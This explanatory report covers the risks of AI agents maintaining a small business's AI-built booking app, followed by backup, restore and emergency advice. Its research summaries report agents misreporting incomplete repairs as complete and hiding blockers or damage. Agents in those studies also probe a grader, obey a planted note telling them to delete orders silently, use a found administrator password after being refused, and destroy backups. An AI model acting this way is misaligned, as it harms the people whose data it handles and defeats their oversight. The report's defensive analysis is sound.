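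Tian and colleagues tested ten methods on a continuous stream of faults, most of them with two cheaper AI models. Over an hour, they introduced about sixty overlapping faults, each lasting four to twelve minutes. The best setup found the cause of 49% of the faults, but no method repaired more than 2.4% before the faults ended. A fixed list of rules that used no AI model achieved that top repair rate. The schedule was much harsher than anything a salon would face. One agent handled none of the faults from start to finish on this schedule, but handled 16.7% when there were only five.

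*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. The agents passed 91.5% of checks that the system worked again and 80.9% of checks that the repair would last. They passed only 38.9% of clean-up checks, though these came from two tasks.

| Test | Conditions | Best at finding the cause | Best at repair |
|---|---|---|---|
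| *SREGym* | One problem at a time | 72.6% | 78.5% |
| Gao and colleagues | One problem at a time, with full control of the machines | Not scored separately | 77.8% of attempts perfect |
| Tian and colleagues | About sixty overlapping faults | 49.1% | 2.4% |
| Fu and colleagues | One outage at a time, with limited permissions | Not scored separately | 64.3% |

The tasks and models differ too much to rank the agents from the table. But it is clear that finding the cause doesn't guarantee a repair. Fu and colleagues cite another study, R2Act, in which between 39.5% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action.

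In DBA-Bench, a set of 106 database problems, human database administrators made a safe repair in 93.4% of cases and the best automated system in 17.9%. The salon has no such administrator, so it is fairer to compare agents with doing nothing, and they can do worse than that too. Tian and colleagues tested one agent design with two AI models. With one model, users had 50% more disruption than if nobody had intervened. With the other, they had slightly less.

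### Restoring lost data

An agent that fails to fix a payment page can usually try again, but if it mishandles damaged data, it may destroy whatever could still be recovered.

In one task set by Gao and colleagues, the agent had to recover a database whose latest changes were in a write-ahead log, a file where the database program records changes before adding them to the main file. Opening the database can make the program process the log and discard it. Of the 18 combinations, 13 opened the database at least once before saving a copy of the log. The science franchise on Railway avoided this danger because its representative copied the files before restarting anything.

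Five combinations averaged a perfect score on the task, so current agents can do this kind of recovery. Probing the grading system may have helped some of them, since 19 of the 22 commands that reviewers flagged for it came from this task.

A technical limit could make an agent back up data before attempting recovery, without the owner needing to know what a write-ahead log is. *FIRE* (2026) includes a check that blocks an agent's recovery commands until the agent has made a sufficient backup, then directs the agent to work on the copy.

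Restoring from a good backup may not require an AI agent. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), a script made typical mistakes in four database programs, such as dropping a table or deleting every row. Another script then followed each vendor's recovery documentation and restored every protected record. The researchers had made the backups just before the mistakes, so there were no newer records to lose. The salon would still have to decide how to keep its weekend bookings, which neither this experiment nor the log-recovery task tested.

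*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found several designs for undoing an agent's mistakes but no shared benchmark to show which worked. The survey mainly covers the agents' own memory, so it is only indirect evidence about undoing mistakes in customer records.

A monitoring agent can also put the backups at risk. In another part of their study, Kaya and colleagues told agents that the database's disk was 95% full and asked them to free space immediately. In more than a fifth of the trials without extra protection, the agent permanently destroyed records in a backup copy kept beside the live data. An automatic low-disk warning could prompt an agent to do the same at the salon while the owner slept.

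### Whether the owner can rely on the agent's report

An agent can report that an app works again when the repair is incomplete. Fu and colleagues recorded 595 trials in which an agent carried out only part of the necessary fix. The agent declared the job complete in 549 of these trials, but only 15 passed.

Kaya and colleagues compared agents' reports with the actual changes in the database. Of 739 trials that caused damage, at least 20% ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent reached its step limit before reporting. In at least 4% of the reports that were written, the agent missed or denied the damage. The agents ran on models small enough to run on a laptop, so these rates may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

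OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also describes early testers' complaints that the models ended tasks too early, though OpenAI believes some reviewers missed late improvements.

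Suppose the salon owner asks such an agent to restore Friday's appointments and the vaccination certificates. The certificates are missing from the backup, so the agent restores only the appointments and reports success. Every statement in its report could be true, but she would learn that the certificates were missing only when she tried to open one. Replit's agent made the opposite error when it told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, although it was possible. The instructions that OpenAI added reduce omissions like the one in the salon example, but a model may not always follow them, and other companies' platforms may not have similar instructions.

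Anyone who can enter text in the app can also influence the report. Kaya and colleagues planted a customer-support note that told automated assistants to delete every cancelled order and not mention it. With four of the database programs, agents that read the note followed it 35% to 48% of the time. The salon's customers can type anything into a booking's notes field, and a monitoring agent might read it.

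Kaya and colleagues advise comparing the data before and after the agent's work. An ordinary program could text the salon's owner the number of appointments for the coming week, once before each repair and once after. She would also need to open a few bookings, because their details can be wrong even when the number is right.

### Approving a command without understanding it

Approval is useful when the person knows something the agent has missed. A programmer can spot a dangerous command. The salon owner knows which customers are coming next week, but the agent typically asks her to approve a command.

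For example, she asks the agent to remove cancelled bookings that are more than a year old. The agent writes "or" instead of "and" in the command, so it would remove every cancelled booking and every booking more than a year old. The approval request on her screen mentions a clean-up, which is what she asked for, so she approves it. The approval step doesn't catch the mistake and only adds a short delay and a record that she agreed. Replit's terms make the customer responsible for approving sensitive actions, so that record might count against her.

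Her request was fairly precise, but many are vaguer. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents given incomplete instructions overstepped the limits of their task in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

Asking for approval at every step would be a poor remedy because it would cause approval fatigue. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to interrupt less. In Codex, it can ask a question while continuing work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate and waits for an answer only when the decision is consequential.

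This would spare the owner many questions she can't answer. But the model decides which decisions are consequential, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database treated the deletion as a minor repair to a practice system. Also, if payments fail at 2 a.m. and the agent has to wait for her permission to replace a token, the app takes no deposits until she wakes up.

The approval step also has to be hard to bypass. Kaya and colleagues gave agents restricted logins and hid an administrator's password in the database. Agents came across the password in 106 trials and used it in 24 of those, usually after the database had refused a command.

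### Previews, second agents and undo

A better request would describe the effect in terms the salon owner can judge. Most owners would stop if they read "This will delete 412 bookings, including all 90 for next week", even if they had never seen a database command.

The numbers in the preview need to come from the database. If the agent writes the preview itself, the misunderstanding that led to the wrong command can also produce a reassuring description of that command. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MongoBench*, argue that writing a valid query is a different skill from predicting what it will do, and built 300 problems to measure prediction. The platform can avoid relying on the agent's prediction by having the database count the affected bookings before it deletes any, though even an accurate preview helps only if the owner reads it.

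A second agent could check every command, including those that run overnight. It should see the original request, the command and the data directly, because the first agent's summary may repeat that agent's mistake. It should also have read-only access, so that it can't cause damage itself.

How much this would help is uncertain. When Fu and colleagues had several AI models judge whether agents had tried to cheat, the judges sometimes disagreed substantially. A salon owner could not settle such a dispute. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that dividing work among specialised agents brings new coordination failures. At the salon, for instance, each agent might assume the other had made the backup.

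Undo requires the least from the owner. If the platform kept deleted bookings for 30 days, she could overlook the preview, approve the wrong command and still recover all the bookings when she noticed on Monday. This would work whichever model wrote the command, as long as the agent could not shorten the 30 days or permanently erase the deleted records.

Undo can't cover everything an agent does. *Always-On Agents* points out that restored data may look correct even though the agent has repeated an action in the outside world. If an agent cancels 90 appointments and the app texts all 90 customers, restoring the calendar does not recall the texts. Messages, refunds and payments therefore need a preview or a limit beforehand, such as no more than ten cancellation texts an hour without the owner's consent. Undo is the best of the three remedies for records inside the app when the person in charge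 can't judge commands.

### Railway's built-in agent

Railway combines approval with undo. Its own agent, a chat assistant in the dashboard, can manage services, find out why a new version of an app won't start and propose code changes. Abdelwahab writes that the agent stages all destructive operations, so the customer can review them before they take effect. The dashboard lists staged changes, and the customer can discard any of them before pressing "deploy". A customer who approves the deletion of a volume by mistake can still undo it within 48 hours.

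According to Abdelwahab, the aim is that no single click should come close to causing irreversible damage. This suits an owner without training better than an approval request alone, because she gets a second chance. She could probably also understand a line in the list that proposed removing a whole database.

His examples of staged changes are adding a service, changing a setting and removing a database. He does not say whether staging also covers commands that delete records inside a database, as happened at the salon. The owner would also have to review proposed code changes, even though she can't read code.

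Staging also depends on recognising which operations are destructive. Even attaching a volume can be destructive if it replaces one that holds data. After Abdelwahab's article appeared, siriuswitje blamed Railway's agent for swapping in an empty volume. It is unclear whether the agent showed that change for review first. The list of changes would have helped only if it had shown that the new volume was empty and the old one was not.

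## A recovery plan for an owner without technical staff

The salon owner can decide how much data she is prepared to lose, keep her own copies and practise restoring them. She can do this even if her platform lacks previews or a 30-day undo, which an owner cannot add.

Public cybersecurity agencies have published most of the advice she needs. It is expert advice based mainly on ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment. It does not come from trials comparing firms that did and didn't follow it. But an agent that deletes a database does much the same damage as an attacker, and the losses of 2025 and 2026 directly support parts of the advice.

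### What the salon can afford to lose

*Back Up Business Data*, a guide for small firms from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends starting with a list of the data the business holds and marking what it could not operate without. A simple spreadsheet is enough for the list. For the salon, the essential data are the appointments and the customers' phone numbers. It could operate without the groomers' notes on allergies, but losing them would hurt. Customers could upload the vaccination certificates again, and an agent could rewrite the code.

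To set a recovery point objective, the owner needs to estimate what a lost booking costs. If staff spend ten minutes tracing each one at $20 an hour, and one customer in ten never comes back for the $70 visit, each lost booking costs about $10.33. The salon took 30 bookings before 5 p.m. on the Friday in the first example, so losing them all would cost about $310.

She can reduce that cost without buying better backups. Lovable can email every form submission to an address the owner chooses, and an agent on another platform could build the same feature. If the app emails each booking, change and cancellation to a mailbox that the agent cannot open, staff can re-enter 30 bookings from those emails in about an hour and a half.

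The prices below are for an app that keeps its data on Supabase's Pro plan, as in the first example. According to Supabase, point-in-time recovery costs $100 a month and needs a larger machine, which adds $5 after the plan's credit.

| Method | Most data missing after a restore | Cost of the Friday accident | Extra cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily backup | 24 hours | $310 | None |
| Daily backup and emailed bookings | 24 hours, but every booking is in the mailbox | $30 | Little or nothing |
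| Point-in-time recovery | 2 minutes | Almost nothing | $105 |

Point-in-time recovery would cost the salon $1,260 a year, so compared with daily backups alone, it would pay for itself only if the salon had four such accidents a year. The owner therefore chooses a recovery point objective of 24 hours for the database and a few minutes for the bookings. A business that takes 300 bookings a day could lose about $3,100 in one accident, so one accident every two and a half years would justify the cost.

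The recovery time objective depends on how much the salon loses while the app is down. The groomers see 18 dogs a day. If a third of those visits fell through because nobody knew who was coming, the salon would lose $420 a day. A list of the next two weeks' appointments, printed every morning, prevents most of that. The salon would still lose some new bookings. It takes about 13 on an average day, and losing a quarter of them would cost about $230. She decides that staff must have a usable list within 15 minutes and the app must be back within one working day.

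These are guesses, and she should correct them after each restore test, as CISA recommends.

### Three copies, two kinds of storage, one elsewhere

The 3-2-1 rule is the standard advice on how many copies to keep. A business keeps three copies of anything important, on two kinds of storage, with one copy in another place. *Protecting Data from Ransomware and Other Data Loss Events*, a guide from NIST's NCCoE, describes the three copies as one primary (live) copy and two backups.

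The rule suits an office with its own server on site, where "another place" means somewhere a fire would not reach. The salon's data is already stored off site, so the copy in another place has to be outside the hosting account. For the same reason, two folders at the same hosting provider should not count as two kinds of storage.

The rule also has a gap, because it does not require any copy to be offline, as James L, a researcher at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), pointed out in *Offline backups in an online world* (2019). The NCSC had seen ransomware encrypt backups on connected drives and reach connected cloud storage. *IT Backup*, from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, adds the missing condition by calling for one of the three copies to be offline, even if the business updates it less often than the others.

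| | Live copy | Second copy | Copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Supabase | Supabase's daily backups, kept for seven days | Nightly export to a second storage provider |
| Certificates | Supabase's file storage | Nightly copy at the second provider | Monthly copy on a USB drive at the owner's home |
| Code | App-building platform | Monthly download at the second provider | The same USB drive |
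| Access tokens and passwords | App's settings | Password manager | Printed sheet in a safe |

Once a month the owner also saves the appointments and customer records to the USB drive as a spreadsheet, then unplugs the drive. That gives her an offline copy she can read without help.

The last item in the table, which NCCoE calls a "go bag", contains the passwords, encryption keys and hosting logins that someone would need to start again. It is kept offline and partly on paper. The salon's bag should include the recovery codes for the owner's email account, since she can reset most other passwords through it. If she encrypts her backups, the bag should also include the key.

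Dreamlit (2026) notes that Lovable's export leaves out the settings for outside sign-in services and the small server programs called Edge Functions. These are easy to forget, so a technician should list them once and put the list in the bag.

### Keeping the agent away from one copy

The owner opens the account at the second storage provider herself, on her phone, with a new password. England's Department for Education similarly advises schools to use a separate login for cloud backups and to let only specifically authorised devices change them. For the salon, that excludes the computer the agent works on, because the agent could find a password saved there, as PocketOS's agent found a token.

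Next, a technician sets up the nightly copy with a credential that can only add backups, as James L recommends. The technician can test this limit while the owner watches by trying to delete a dummy file with that credential. If the limit works, the storage provider should reject the deletion.

NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (2024) advises keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number. If the salon kept only the last 30 copies and a faulty job made 30 in one night, all the good ones would be gone by morning. The NCSC's example of a sensible policy is to keep daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year. With that policy, an owner who came back from a ten-day holiday to an empty calendar could still restore it.

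If 150 dogs each have a two-megabyte certificate, a full copy is about 0.3 gigabytes, and 42 copies take up 12.6 gigabytes. Backblaze's *B2 Cloud Storage Pricing* lists the first 10 gigabytes as free and the rest at $6.95 a month per terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), so storage would cost the salon about two cents a month.

The technician costs far more. Suppose she charges $90 an hour and spends an hour on the salon each quarter.

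| Item | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Supabase Pro plan | $25 |
| Second storage provider | $0.02 |
| Technician | $30 |
| **Total** | **About $55** |
| Total with point-in-time recovery | About $160 |

Setting up the copies might take another four hours, at a one-time cost of $360. An owner who doesn't want to depend on a technician's script could pay a backup service instead. SimpleBackups offers to copy the database, files, functions and settings to storage the customer owns, as often as every hour (*Supabase Backup*). Hourly copies would also reduce the data at risk to an hour's worth.

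### A restore test with ten bookings

People who learn to build apps from beginners' guides may never hear of a restore test. freeCodeCamp's guide to using Lovable responsibly includes a 15-item release checklist that does not mention backups. *AI-Built App Production Checklist* (Dubey, 2026) includes a tested restore among six checks to make before customers use an app, though Dubey writes for a firm that sells such work.

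In aichance's *App Crash Lab*, a task-list app exported a backup and then could not load the same file because one task had a category the user had created. A task with a built-in category was restored normally. The demonstration used one app and made-up data, so it cannot show how common the fault is, but it suggests testing restoration with unusual records as well as ordinary ones.

The salon owner can run a test like this every quarter:

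1. The evening before, she writes ten bookings on paper with the dog's name, the date, the time and the phone number. She includes a customer with two dogs, a name with an accent, a booking that someone moved and the newest booking of the day. She also notes the total for the coming week.
2. After the nightly copy has run, she makes a fake booking for a dog called Not In Backup.
3. The technician loads the copy into a temporary project, separate from the live one, with reminder texts switched off. The owner notes the starting time.
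4. She opens the appointments table in the temporary project and looks for her ten bookings. She compares the weekly total with her note and opens three certificates from the backup.
5. She looks for Not In Backup. If it is there, she is looking at the live data by mistake, and the test has proved nothing.
6. She writes down the result and the time it took.

The backup passes if all ten bookings and the total match, the certificates open, the fake booking is missing, and the work took less than a day. The owner can judge all of this without technical knowledge.

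Checking ten bookings will usually reveal widespread damage but could miss a small fault. Ten records chosen at random would all look right about 6% of the time if a quarter of all records were wrong, and about 35% of the time if one in ten were. Checking the weekly total catches missing records that the sample misses, and checking the odd cases catches faults like the one in the task-list app.

The loading step needs a technician because the salon's backups don't work with Supabase's button for restoring into a new project. The button requires a type of backup that small databases on the Pro plan get only if the owner buys point-in-time recovery. Supabase intends to move every project to that type eventually. The salon could then use the button, but it could no longer download its daily backups from the dashboard. Even a project restored with the button lacks the uploaded files, as SimpleBackups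 points out, so the certificates always need a separate test.

Supabase bills projects by the hour, so a four-hour test costs about five cents. Deleting the temporary project afterwards is the riskiest part, because deleting the live project by mistake would destroy its backups too. The technician should give the temporary project an unmistakable name and delete it herself. She could also automate the loading, as Alexey Grigorev did, so that the owner only has to do the checking.

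The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests a five-minute test that anyone can do between full tests: pick one important file, restore it, open it and note the result. CISA says a business should be able to restore all or part of its data, and to go back at least seven days.

### Recovering the deleted bookings without losing the new ones

A restore returns the whole database to an earlier moment, so correct entries made since then are lost too. Bubble's *Database Copy & Backups* calls this a dangerous operation and gives the example of people who signed up after the chosen date. HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5* (2026) argues that recovery should start from what ought to be true now. HYCU sells backup software, so its article is a sales argument, but the salon's weekend illustrates the point.

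When the owner discovers Friday's deletion on Monday morning, she has Friday's midnight backup, a live calendar with only the weekend's bookings, and the mailbox.

| Kind of entry | In the backup | In the live calendar | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked before Friday | Yes | No | Put it back |
| Booked on Friday before the deletion | No | No | Re-enter it from the email |
| Cancelled on Friday before the deletion | Yes | No | Leave it out |
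| Booked over the weekend | No | Yes | Keep it, but check for a clash |

A cancelled appointment looks the same as one the agent deleted, since both are in the backup and missing from the calendar. The owner can distinguish them only by the cancellation email. Without it, a groomer would restore the cancelled appointment and keep an hour free for a dog that isn't coming.

To merge the records, the owner switches off online booking so the calendar stops changing, and saves a copy of the live data. The technician loads the backup into a separate project and exports its appointments. They put both lists into one spreadsheet, add Friday's bookings from the mailbox, remove the cancellations and sort everything by date and groomer.

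Any clashes then show up as two dogs booked into one slot. The deleted calendar was full for the coming week, with 90 appointments, but it looked empty to customers all weekend. If 15 of the weekend's 40 bookings were for that week, almost all 15 took a slot that was already booked. No backup method can resolve these clashes. The owner might give each slot to whoever booked it first, and phone the other customer to offer a choice of new times and a discount.

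Before reopening the app, the owner checks the number of appointments. If the backup held 150 future appointments, 30 were added and 3 removed on Friday, and 40 were added over the weekend, the calendar should contain 217. A total of 187 would probably mean that Friday's bookings were still missing. The technician switches the reminder texts back on only when the total is right. Someone also has to compare the deposits with the card processor's records, because restoring the calendar does not issue refunds.

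### Who does what

CISA's *Cyber Guidance for Small Businesses* divides its advice by role. In a salon with four employees, roles are too vague, since everyone can assume a role belongs to someone else. Each duty needs a named person, including duties the platform or the agent carries out, because neither can answer to the owner as a person can. In this example, the owner is Dana, the receptionist is Luis and the outside technician is Priya.

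| Who carries out the duty | Duty | Person who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Choose the objectives, pay the hosting bill and judge the restore test | Dana |
| Owner's staff | Print the appointments every morning and read the alerts | Luis |
| Platform | Make the daily backups | Luis, who checks the newest date every Monday |
| Platform | Answer requests for help after a loss | Priya, who writes them |
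| Agent | Make only the changes that the owner asked for | Dana, who gives it tasks |
| Agent | Work without access to the independent copy | Priya, who controls the credentials |
| Technician | Run the nightly copy, load the restore test and repair the app | Priya, or her colleague Sam when she is away |

The platform's support is the weakest part of this arrangement. Supabase's Pro plan includes email support but no guaranteed response time, so the salon cannot count on an answer within its working day.

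NCCoE recommends testing how well people understand their responsibilities and authority. Once a year, Dana could leave the shop for an hour and ask Luis to start the emergency procedure without her. If he doesn't know that he is allowed to switch off online booking, she will have found the problem before a real emergency.

### Buying the missing skill

The salon could pay for a freelance technician on a retainer, a managed service provider or an ordinary booking product.

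Wbcom Designs' *What Clients Still Pay an Agency For After AI Builders* (2026) argues that AI has made the first version of a site cheap, but clients still need support, off-site backups and tested restores. Wbcom sells those services. The losses described earlier partly support its argument, since several owners needed someone who could find a copy and load it.

A managed service provider is a company that runs other firms' computer systems, often including their email and laptops. It can have someone on duty when a freelancer is unavailable. But it may not want to repair undocumented software written by an agent, so the owner should ask whether it will before signing. NCCoE also warns that attackers target these companies because a weakness in the provider exposes its customers.

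An ordinary subscription booking product would remove most of the work, because the vendor handles infrastructure, maintenance and security, as The Record noted in its report on a 2026 NCSC blog post about vibe coding. The NCSC post warned that AI-generated code can be unreliable and hard to maintain. The owner would still need to download her appointments regularly, because an employee could delete them or the vendor could close her account.

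| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer on a retainer | Knows this app | May be away when it fails | An owner who needs features that no product offers |
| Managed service provider | Can offer cover at all hours | May not support AI-written apps | A firm with several systems to look after |
| Off-the-shelf product | The vendor runs and repairs it | Less control over features and price | A business with ordinary needs |

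For a salon that only takes bookings, deposits and certificates, an off-the-shelf booking service is probably the best choice. The recovery plan costs about $55 a month, plus perhaps two hours of staff time worth $40. If a booking service did the same job for $60, the owner would need a good reason to keep her own app.

If she does keep it, she can use NCCoE's guide as a list of questions for whoever she hires. She can ask when the provider last restored a customer's data and how long it took, which files it does not copy, in what order it would bring the parts back, and where the passwords would be if its office lost its own systems. A provider who has never run a restore test cannot give a measured restore time.

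### The emergency sheet

The first step is to stop the agent, because an attempted repair can destroy what is still recoverable, which was the danger in Gao and colleagues' log-recovery task. A minor drawback is that the agent may leave a change half finished. Some work may also continue after the agent is stopped. Lovable can still apply a database change after reporting that it timed out, so someone has to check what happened to the last request.

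Blocking the agent's access token is safer than closing the chat. But nobody should change the database password yet, because on Replit that can make the data from before the change impossible to view, even within the recovery period.

The salon keeps this page on paper beside the till, with the blanks filled in:

**If bookings are missing or look wrong**

1. **Stop the agent.** Press Stop in the chat. On the hosting page (address: ____), block the token called "agent". Do not ask the agent to fix anything.
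2. **Do not press** Restore, Rollback, Restart, Wipe or Delete.
3. **Write down** the time, what you can see and what someone last asked the agent to do. Photograph the screen.
4. **Switch off** online booking and reminder texts (instructions: ____).
5. **Work from this morning's printed list.** Take new bookings on paper.
6. **Phone Priya** (____). If she has not answered in 30 minutes, phone Sam (____).
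7. **Write to the hosting provider** (____): "We have lost production data. Please preserve every backup and snapshot, including any that we cannot see."
8. **Find the date** when the last good backup expires: ____. Finish before then.
9. **Restore to a separate copy.** Check ten bookings, then merge the old and new entries.
10. **Reopen** when the total is right. Give the agent access again last.

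Steps 1 to 6 need no technical skill, and Luis should reach the printed list in step 5 within the 15 minutes the owner allowed. Step 7 is worth trying because AWS and Railway both had copies their customers could not see, although Railway refused several later requests. A salon in the EU should add the data protection regulator's address and the 72-hour deadline for reporting a risky loss of personal data.

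### What platforms could do by default

Most owners will never write such a sheet, so safer defaults would protect more people. The NCSC's principles for backup services describe several defaults that an app-building platform could also adopt for live data.

One safeguard is soft delete, which keeps deleted data for a limited time where no customer account can reach it. The agent usually works through the customer's account, so it could not erase that data. Another is for the backup service to accept a large deletion only after the customer confirms it through a separate channel, such as a code sent to her phone. The NCSC also recommends that alerts be on by default for mass deletion requests and stopped backups. Soft delete depends on such alerts, because an owner who notices the deletion too late cannot recover the data.

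The NCSC also wants customers to be able to test a restore on demand without disturbing their live systems. Supabase's new-project button lets them do this, but the smallest paying customers have to buy a $100 add-on to get it, and they are the least likely to have a technician who could run such a test by hand. A platform could run the test itself each month and send the owner a message such as "Tuesday's backup contains 217 future bookings, 90 of them next week."

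Some of these defaults already exist. Bubble continuously backs up the live database, Replit turns on seven days of point-in-time recovery, and Lovable asks for confirmation before running a destructive command that the owner types into its database editor. The evidence that defaults help comes from individual cases, such as Railway's change to its API. Nobody has compared rates of data loss across platforms with different settings.

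Platforms can fairly object to the cost of these backups, though it is small for paying customers. Thirty full daily copies of a one-gigabyte database take up 30 gigabytes, which costs about 21 cents a month to store at Backblaze's list price. With free projects included, covering all of Lovable's 50 million projects at that rate would cost more than $10 million a month, while covering only the 2.5 million that may be live would cost about $520,000. A platform could reasonably limit full protection to published apps that hold customers' data.

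Keeping deleted data can also conflict with privacy. If a customer asks the salon to erase her details, European law normally gives the salon a month to respond. A 30-day hold fits that limit only if the salon acts at once, so the owner would need a way to erase one person's records sooner. It should work for only one person at a time, because otherwise an agent could use it to erase everyone's records.

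The hardest objection to requiring phone confirmation for deletions is that it would annoy people who delete data often. A programmer who clears test data 20 times a day would soon switch the feature off. The rule could apply only to production databases, and only when a command would remove more than, say, 20 records. The salon's staff usually delete one or two bookings at a time, so the owner would get requests rarely enough that she would read them.

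A platform cannot provide an independent copy entirely by itself, because it would control that copy. When an owner publishes her app, the platform could let her choose a destination, such as a storage account she already has, and send a readable list of customers and appointments there every night. Owners could decline the copy.
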